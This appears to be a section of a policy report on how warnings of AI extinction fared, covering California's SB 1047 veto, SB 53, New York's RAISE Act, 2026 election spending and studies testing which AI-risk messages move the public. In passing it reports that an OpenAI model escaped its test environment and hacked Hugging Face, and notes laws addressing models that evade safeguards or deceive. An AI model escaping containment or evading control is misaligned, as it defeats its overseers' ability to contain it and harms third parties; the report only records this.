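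The public seemed to like the bill, though each side's polling supported its own position. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that support among Californians rose from about 59% in July to about 70% in late August. It told respondents that the law would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against after telling people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the call, so neither poll shows how many votes a governor would lose by rejecting it.

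### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

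In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention extinction. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks", and wrote of protecting people against "actual threats". This was close to the critics' distinction between present harms and hypothetical ones. In California in 2024, bills on present harms became law while the one bill inspired by extinction warnings failed. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction argument were right and extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms.

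Some of Newsom's reasoning is hard to follow. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to cover more models, and he could have asked for a bill that did so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported SB 1047, replied on his blog, thezvi, that restricting particular uses cannot work for a model capable of catastrophe, because nobody can enforce the restrictions on its users, let alone on the model. Newsom also had an economic reason for caution. Near the top of his message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

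### The regulatory capture argument

Critics of the warnings had expected the leading companies to welcome a law like this. In June 2023, a week after the CAIS statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported American state bans on alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported them because they stood to make money selling it illegally. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually won such campaigns. He said AI safety also had Baptists, who truly feared catastrophe, and bootleggers, the company leaders who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and free models.

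Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar accusation that October. He said some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for the same purpose.

Safety rules could plausibly favour large companies, because a licence or a safety test costs roughly the same whatever the company's size. If a test costs $5m, a company with $5bn in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the test, while a company with $10m spends half. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three weeks before Andreessen's essay. The argument does not depend on Altman being insincere, since a person can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy.

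If company leaders had stressed extinction mainly to win rules that shut out rivals, their companies should have supported SB 1047. Most did not.

| Company | What its leaders had said about extreme risk | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the CAIS statement | Opposed |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind signed the CAIS statement | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Senior executives signed the CAIS statement | Sought amendments |
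| Anthropic | Its chief executive signed the CAIS statement | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, signed the pause letter | Musk supported it |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist rejected the warnings | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Andreessen rejected the warnings | Opposed |

The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) named OpenAI and Meta among the bill's opponents and Musk and Anthropic among its supporters. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Google disapproved of the bill and described Andreessen Horowitz as loudly opposed. Anthropic, which took longest to decide, said in a letter of 23 July that it could support the bill if Wiener amended it (Los Angeles Times, 2024). After he adopted several of its suggestions, Fortune (2024)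 quoted the company as saying that the benefits "likely outweigh the costs".

Of the five companies whose leaders had warned of extreme risks, only Anthropic and xAI supported the bill. They were the youngest of the five and had less of a market position to protect than Google or Microsoft. The bill would also have done little to exclude startups, which could not have spent $100m on a single model. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies, but it would be odd for Google to pay lobbyists to defeat a law that protected it from competition.

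Defenders of the capture argument could reply that Musk was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI and may have liked the idea of regulating it, and that Anthropic already had a written safety policy, so it would have had less to change than its rivals. OpenAI objected that the federal government should set such rules, and a company can oppose a state law that makes it liable for disasters while still wanting a federal licence that keeps competitors out. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win licences. The evidence is strong against the claim that the big companies as a group used fear to obtain binding rules, but weaker against the claim that a particular company favours the rules it can most easily meet, as David Sacks alleged of Anthropic in October 2025.

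### A European version of the argument

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, makes almost the opposite charge, that warnings of extinction help companies avoid binding rules. It compares AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives found a better method than the cigarette companies had. They talked about the end of civilisation, which made the documented problems look small, presented themselves as the only people able to control the technology, and then offered voluntary rules.

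The history of SB 1047 fits the idea that AI companies value warnings because they lead to voluntary rules better than it fits Andreessen's theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta all promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models before release, but they opposed Wiener when he proposed to make such promises enforceable.

A company that believed the warnings about extinction but wanted to avoid lawsuits would also have opposed SB 1047. AlgorithmWatch says executives may have secretly agreed to promote the extinction story, but thinks it more likely that they noticed how well it worked and kept telling it. This strategy would have been risky, because the same warnings helped to produce SB 1047 and may have led to more regulation of the biggest models in Europe. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act in 2021 had no special duties for general-purpose models such as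 GPT-4. The final Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI had already lobbied against strict treatment of general-purpose models in 2022, before any of the prominent warnings, so talk of extinction did not prompt its initial resistance to the Act.

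### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that drew on their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. Legislators passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after they agreed to amend it.

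| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100m to train | Companies with over $500m in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ calculations | The same as SB 53 |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or $500m of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage | The same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish with redactions | Publish and follow | Publish in greater detail and follow |
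| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

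Both new laws covered the same subject as SB 1047 but dropped most of the provisions that companies had opposed. For a model that cost $500m in computing, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $50m to $1m. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, and proposed only that they disclose whether they could. New York's legislators had passed a bill that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30m, but Hochul had both provisions removed in negotiations. She had first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with California's, but legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new office to enforce the law.

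Supporters presented California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly as a way to make companies disclose what they were doing about catastrophic risks. This made the laws easier to defend than SB 1047, because legislators could support disclosure without knowing how dangerous AI was. SB 53 also drew on advice that Newsom had commissioned, which made it hard for him to object. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it.

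The laws nevertheless kept provisions on loss of control. California requires companies to say how they deal with the risk that a model will get around their safeguards, and to report some kinds of dangerous deception by models. New York's law lists a model evading its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe. Neither law mentions extinction, but a legislature probably would not have written such clauses in 2022. In September 2026 Newsom also signed two bills that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems, a weaker version of an idea he had vetoed.

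### Attempts to override state laws

The industry's supporters in Washington tried to have federal law override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. A later attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed at the end of the year.

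Few of those 99 senators were thinking mainly of extinction. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the amendment, wanted to protect laws on children's safety and the copying of musicians' voices. Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. People who feared extinction were on the winning side because the moratorium also threatened many laws unrelated to extinction risk.

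On 11 December 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court or Congress has to legislate. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that pre-emption was still a central dispute between the two sides' political groups in November 2026.

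### The 2026 elections

Those groups were mostly super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes the candidates Leading the Future favours as people in both parties who oppose a "patchwork" of state rules. Public First, a rival network, supports stricter oversight.

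| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125m (Scripps News) | $80m, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News) |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54m (NDTV Profit) | More than $63m (NDTV Profit) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), published between the primaries and the November vote, gives the fundraising totals. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published shortly after the election, gives the spending and the results. The side that wanted more regulation had raised less but, by its own count, spent more.

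Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8m against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Industry donors could point to his defeat as a warning to other legislators. But Public First spent $15m supporting him, so his defeat is poor evidence that industry money decided the result. According to NDTV Profit, the campaign also provoked such strong protests from OpenAI's employees that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25m.

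After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. By late October they had spent $50.7m on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal election records, as summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

In November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law, won election to Congress with Public First's backing. In South Carolina, two industry-linked committees spent $4.8m on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future still had a much higher success rate than Public First, at about 85% against 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Some of the winners may also not support its aims. It spent over $2m on adverts supporting Byron Donalds,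 who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI laws.

These results cannot show how voters felt about AI safety. Democrats did well across the country, for many reasons, and would probably have won several of these seats anyway. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes successful Democrats in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres. HR NEWS notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. In his victory speech on election night, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning that their AI might cause human extinction. He used the companies' own warnings as a reason to distrust them.

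### Would any costly rule have met this opposition?

Much of the resistance to SB 1047 looks like the opposition that any expensive regulation provokes. The organisations registered against the bill in June 2024 included the California Land Title Association, the Flasher Barricade Association and a group representing petrol stations and convenience shops. These groups presumably had no position on superintelligence, but they were part of a business coalition that objected to liability and compliance costs.

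The cryptocurrency industry has also fought regulation, although nobody had warned that its products might cause human extinction. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166m on the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future, which had copied its methods. An industry with enough money and enough to lose will evidently fight regulation even without extinction warnings. The moratorium proposed in 2025 was also indiscriminate, because it would have blocked state laws on bias and deepfakes as well as those on catastrophic risk.

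The response to SB 53 also suggests that companies were reacting more to the cost of regulation than to the idea of extinction. The bill dealt with the same dangers as SB 1047, came from the same senator and followed another year of warnings, but it had lower fines, was much cheaper to comply with and met much less opposition. The comparison is imperfect, because Newsom's experts had also given SB 53 a respectability that SB 1047 lacked.

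Andreessen attacked the warnings in June 2023, before any American legislature had a serious bill on frontier models, and compared the people who believed them to an apocalyptic cult. As an investor, he also had obvious reasons to fear regulation, so nobody can know how much he would have spent opposing a law motivated by some other concern. But LeCun and Lofgren also objected specifically to the idea of existential risk, and Lofgren was willing to regulate AI for other reasons. Critics like her opposed the bill partly because of its connection with extinction.

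## The blunt campaigns of 2025 and tests of which messages work

Supporters of SB 1047 disagreed about why it failed. One person who helped draft it thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have passed. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought it had been too timid. In 2025, he and other campaigners bluntly told the public and politicians that superintelligence could kill everyone. Meanwhile, researchers were starting to test which messages about AI make people want to act, and messages about extinction did badly.

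### The case for speaking bluntly

Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. In *A case for courage*, published in June 2025, he argued that politicians such as JD Vance and Ted Cruz instead saw an ordinary dispute over regulating a growing industry, since they talked about AI rules as a gift to the largest technology companies or a handicap in the race with China. He thought modest proposals encouraged that view. Listeners would not expect people who really believed everyone was going to die to ask for annual reports, he argued, so they suspect them of wanting something else.

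Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger plainly, which he says people can do politely and while admitting that others disagree. He criticises people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic but talk only about terrorists using AI to make weapons, or who call the risk small when they think it is large. He describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might one day help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could begin within three years.

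Soares conceded that the veto fitted his friend's explanation as well as his own. His better evidence was the response to a book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Others who responded well included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised, but still unsure whether bluntness would have worked in 2023.

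This evidence is weaker than it looks. Soares and Yudkowsky reached many of the endorsers through acquaintances, and got few replies when they wrote to famous strangers. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly. Recommending a book also commits a person to much less than voting for the policies its authors want.

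Some readers who shared Soares's worries objected to his advice. One thought it a mistake to talk as if a belief were obvious when the listener did not find it so, because the listener may feel insulted or unable to disagree. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023) had similarly warned that if a speaker sounds almost certain of doom, busy people will decide that the speaker is crazy and get on with their day. The post pointed out that half of the American public had grown more sceptical about climate change as the evidence became stronger, and predicted that frightening behaviour by AI systems would help to change people's minds.

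### A book, a statement and a hundred parliamentarians

The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. They believe a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours would kill everyone while pursuing them. They call for an international treaty to stop its development, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and divided reviewers. They also asked people to pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 others made the same pledge. A little over 1,000 people had pledged when one supporter checked in 2026.

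On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Unlike the institute's pause letter, its preamble listed extinction among the dangers. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, over three times as many as signed the letter. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

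The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the CAIS statement but did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. The campaign attracted a wider range of politicians and celebrities but lost the executives who had made news in 2023 by admitting their fears. No government adopted the ban in the year that followed.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefed British parliamentarians one at a time on the risk of extinction, then asked them to support a short statement. The statement cited experts' warnings of extinction, said that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A team of three did most of the work. According to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, ControlAI says that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties have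 given their support. Even if all of them sat at Westminster, that would be only about one in fifteen members of its two houses. But the number is impressive for such a small team, and it shows that many politicians will sign a warning that campaigners had often thought too strange for them. The law they asked for, which Labour had promised in 2024, was still stalled in mid-2026.

None of this changed national opinion much. In YouGov's American surveys, concern about extinction was hardly higher in spring 2026 than in June 2025, before the book and the Superintelligence Statement. The Oscar-winning documentary maker Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in March 2026, but it did no better. The reception was mixed, and he told reporters he had expected the film to have a bigger impact.

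Soares agreed that the message had not spread far. "The message never broke containment until now," he said in September 2026, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, after Jacob Coxon's resignation had caused much greater alarm. His publisher told him that he had sold more books that Wednesday than he usually did in a week. So a bestseller and a statement with more than 100,000 signatures had mostly failed to get people to hear the message. That is consistent with *A case for courage*, in which he argued that people respond well to plain speech once they hear it. The campaigns may have prepared some of those who later spread Coxon's warning, though nobody has measured that.

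### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The day before the Superintelligence Statement appeared, the Seismic Foundation finished an American survey that suggested such appeals would not mobilise many people. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages of similar length to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested them on 1,063 adults on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the results by age, sex, region, education and vote in the 2024 election.

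They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each participant therefore saw each of the 18 messages about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18), alongside different messages. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and around zero if they pick it equally often for both. Unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments, this method makes people choose between messages.

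Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among 18–24-year-olds, where it came fourth of six, which fits YouGov's finding that young people are the most concerned about extinction. A message's theme mattered more than its technique, such as telling a story or appealing to expert consensus.

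MaxDiff only compares messages with each other. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it shows that other messages appealed to people more, but not whether extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing or neither. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a subject. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Better-written extinction messages might also have done better, but the extinction theme was weak across so many groups that a very different result is unlikely.

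Trippenbach and colleagues also found a reason to doubt their winning theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, and participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

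The foundation's survey of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025 had similar results. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on low incomes worried more than others. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that are making life less secure, rather than as a separate problem.

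To find people who might be easier to mobilise, they sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world. Two groups stood out as both worried and politically active. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI enthusiastically but fear for their careers. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off, and worry more about society than about themselves. World Guardians do consider existential risk, mostly in connection with dangers they already recognise, such as war. An average score for the whole public can therefore miss an audience for warnings about catastrophe, though probably a small one.

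### What people searched for

Google searches also suggested that warnings of extinction had made little lasting impression. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Interest in "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement came out and barely moved during the Bletchley Park summit. It rose again in August 2025, but only alongside a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide" after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero on the same chart until the news about suicide, when they also rose.

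Google reports searches relative to the busiest point on a chart, so "near zero" can still mean a lot of people. Someone worried about superintelligence might also search for Hinton's name or "AI takeover" instead of "AI extinction". A single surge after one lawsuit does not establish that stories about children generally lead people to look up regulation. Even so, the chart makes it hard to argue that the 2023 warnings created lasting popular interest in the subject.

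### Why extinction might fail to mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid the subject or cling more tightly to their existing beliefs. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square, the last needs about nine quintillion grains, which almost nobody guesses. People who make this mistake will find it hard to believe that AI could improve itself very quickly. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

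These are reasonable guesses, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The first explanation, that people shut out reminders of death, also fits badly with the Zurich experiments, in which headlines about extinction made people more likely to believe in the danger. It fits badly with the television film *The Day After* (1983) too, which showed Americans their own deaths in a nuclear war and is one of the paper's examples of successful campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That would support the third explanation, about personal experience, but it weakens the first.

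The authors have an interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which runs campaigns about AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious wish to see that message fail. But they recommend campaigns about jobs, children and relationships, which campaign organisations can offer to run.

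They hope such campaigns would reduce the risk of extinction too. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against more extreme dangers. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at parental controls and age limits, which would calm the public but do nothing about superintelligence.

### Later message tests

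Extinction also ranked last in a larger trial in Britain in March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, registered its plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. The group describes the trial in its Truthout article, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. On an index of willingness to act, the most effective argument scored 100.

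| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab (in Truthout) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 Britons |
| Tested | 18 messages on six themes | 11 arguments |
| Method | Choosing the best and worst of four messages | Random assignment to an argument |
| Most effective | Jobs, then children | AI's effect on the environment |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 out of 100 |
| Extinction | Last of six | Last of eleven, at 14 out of 100 |

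The two tests had conflicting results on jobs, which may be due to the difference in country or method. The Seismic Foundation did not test the environment. Because the tests used such different methods, their agreement on extinction is more convincing than either result alone.

Social Change Lab also found that willingness to act was linked more to anger than to fear. Anger needs someone to blame, and a local data centre gives people a company to blame and a planning meeting where they can complain. Extinction may do badly because even readers who believe in the risk cannot see what they could do about it. Some of the group's other findings support this. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the group found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. If so, the issue that frightened people most was not the one that made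 them most willing to act.

People may also find extinction hard to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it more than those based on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A story about the death of eight billion people is very different from one about an identifiable victim.

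Warnings of catastrophe may work better at the end of an argument than at the beginning. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence appealed to all four groups. It started with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, and nobody could have used the second step before the summer of 2026, because the hack had not happened. The result still suggests that campaigners can talk about the worst danger without opening with it.

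### Whether willingness to act predicts action

Saying that a message would make you write to a politician is much easier than actually writing to one. Social Change Lab partly addressed this by offering participants a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. But signing a petition during a survey takes only a few seconds. The group had also warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that succeed in an experiment may not mobilise anyone outside it.

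What people say they support may not even predict whether they will sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had AI models talk to people about petitions on eight issues, and measured both their stated support and whether they signed. Changes in stated support did not track changes in signing. The experiments were not about AI risk, but they give a reason to distrust any ranking of messages based only on what people say would persuade them.

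People's actions outside surveys mostly support the ranking, at least on extinction. In February 2026 PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier models, helped organise a march through London. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 and called it the biggest AI protest Britain had seen. Even that crowd included illustrators worried about their work and people who had come about data centres' water use. At about the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. In Seattle, according to Truthout, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it voted for a moratorium on data centres.

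The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI. People living near a proposed data centre have a direct stake and a decision to influence, so they might have turned out whatever the slogan. Extinction warnings can also recruit people when the news is alarming enough. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI gained about 100 volunteers per week after the Hugging Face hack and 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. That is a large rise for PauseAI, but still very few people.

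### What the Harvard event showed

People who hear a whole argument about extinction may respond differently from people who read one sentence. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about his book at Harvard for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised objections, and then took questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 audience members' answers before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

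The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of the range the middle person chose. A few people moving up one range can therefore raise the median by 20 points. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before.

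| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' views changed most, as Soares would have predicted. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried and two became less worried, but ten people are too few to tell us much.

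The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, so their estimates are not evidence of what the public believes. The change in their estimates is more informative because it compares the same people an hour apart. It shows that blunt arguments can persuade at least some willing listeners who are new to them, but not whether people who would never have come would react the same way.

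There are other reasons for caution. No comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and might have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Most importantly, Kestin and Soares measured belief and not action, so their result is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's. An hour's argument may convince people that AI is likely to kill them without leading them to act, for example by joining a march.

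### Whether radical groups hurt moderate ones

Blunt messages can also affect a movement by attracting people who want more drastic action. PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience, and *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that some activists who wanted it founded Stop AI. In September 2025 one of these activists, Guido Reichstadter, stopped eating for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and another campaigner began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's in London. The strikers got press coverage, but neither company responded. A newer British group, Pull the Plug, interrupts industry events.

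Researchers call the influence of such groups on their more moderate allies the radical flank effect. It might be positive, if radicals draw attention to the cause and make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if people think of both as extremists. There is almost no direct evidence on AI, so the best guide is research on other movements, especially environmental ones.

*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* is about Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. The study had no control group, so something else during its two weeks could have contributed. The researchers cite earlier work by Feinberg and colleagues, who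 found that extreme protests put people off a movement.

A later experiment did have a control group. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 people who had just read one of 100 British news articles about disruptive protests with 649 who had not. The readers gave the environment a higher priority, and the other effects were mixed but mostly favourable. This is encouraging for campaigners whose main problem is that the public pays little attention to their issue. But most people had known about climate change for decades, whereas a disruptive protest about superintelligence might be the first thing someone hears about it.

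Some people who fear AI have gone beyond peaceful disruption. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat attributed to a Stop AI activist, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and other campaigners condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* found that, judging by social media comments, many people outside the AI world were delighted by the attack.

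Those comments don't show what the public thinks, and nobody seems to have measured whether the attack changed support for AI safety. Experiments on violence in other movements offer limited help. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises one in which 485 Britons read an invented news report about a campaign against animal products, with the protesters' tactics ranging from peaceful to violent. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics, so a movement may lose its own supporters first. The attack also gave opponents an argument against blunt warnings, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified.

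### Why legislators may respond when crowds do not

A message that leaves most of the public unmoved can still work on politicians. ControlAI needed to persuade a few hundred people at most, and could meet each of them privately for long enough to answer objections, which is closer to the Harvard lecture than to a one-line message in an online survey. Legislators also already have the means to act, whereas members of the public may wonder what they could do about superintelligence.

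Politicians have professional reasons to listen as well. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that they are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. Voters who ignore a warning don't face that risk. People who work in national security spend their careers on improbable catastrophes, which might explain why they responded so well to Soares and Yudkowsky.

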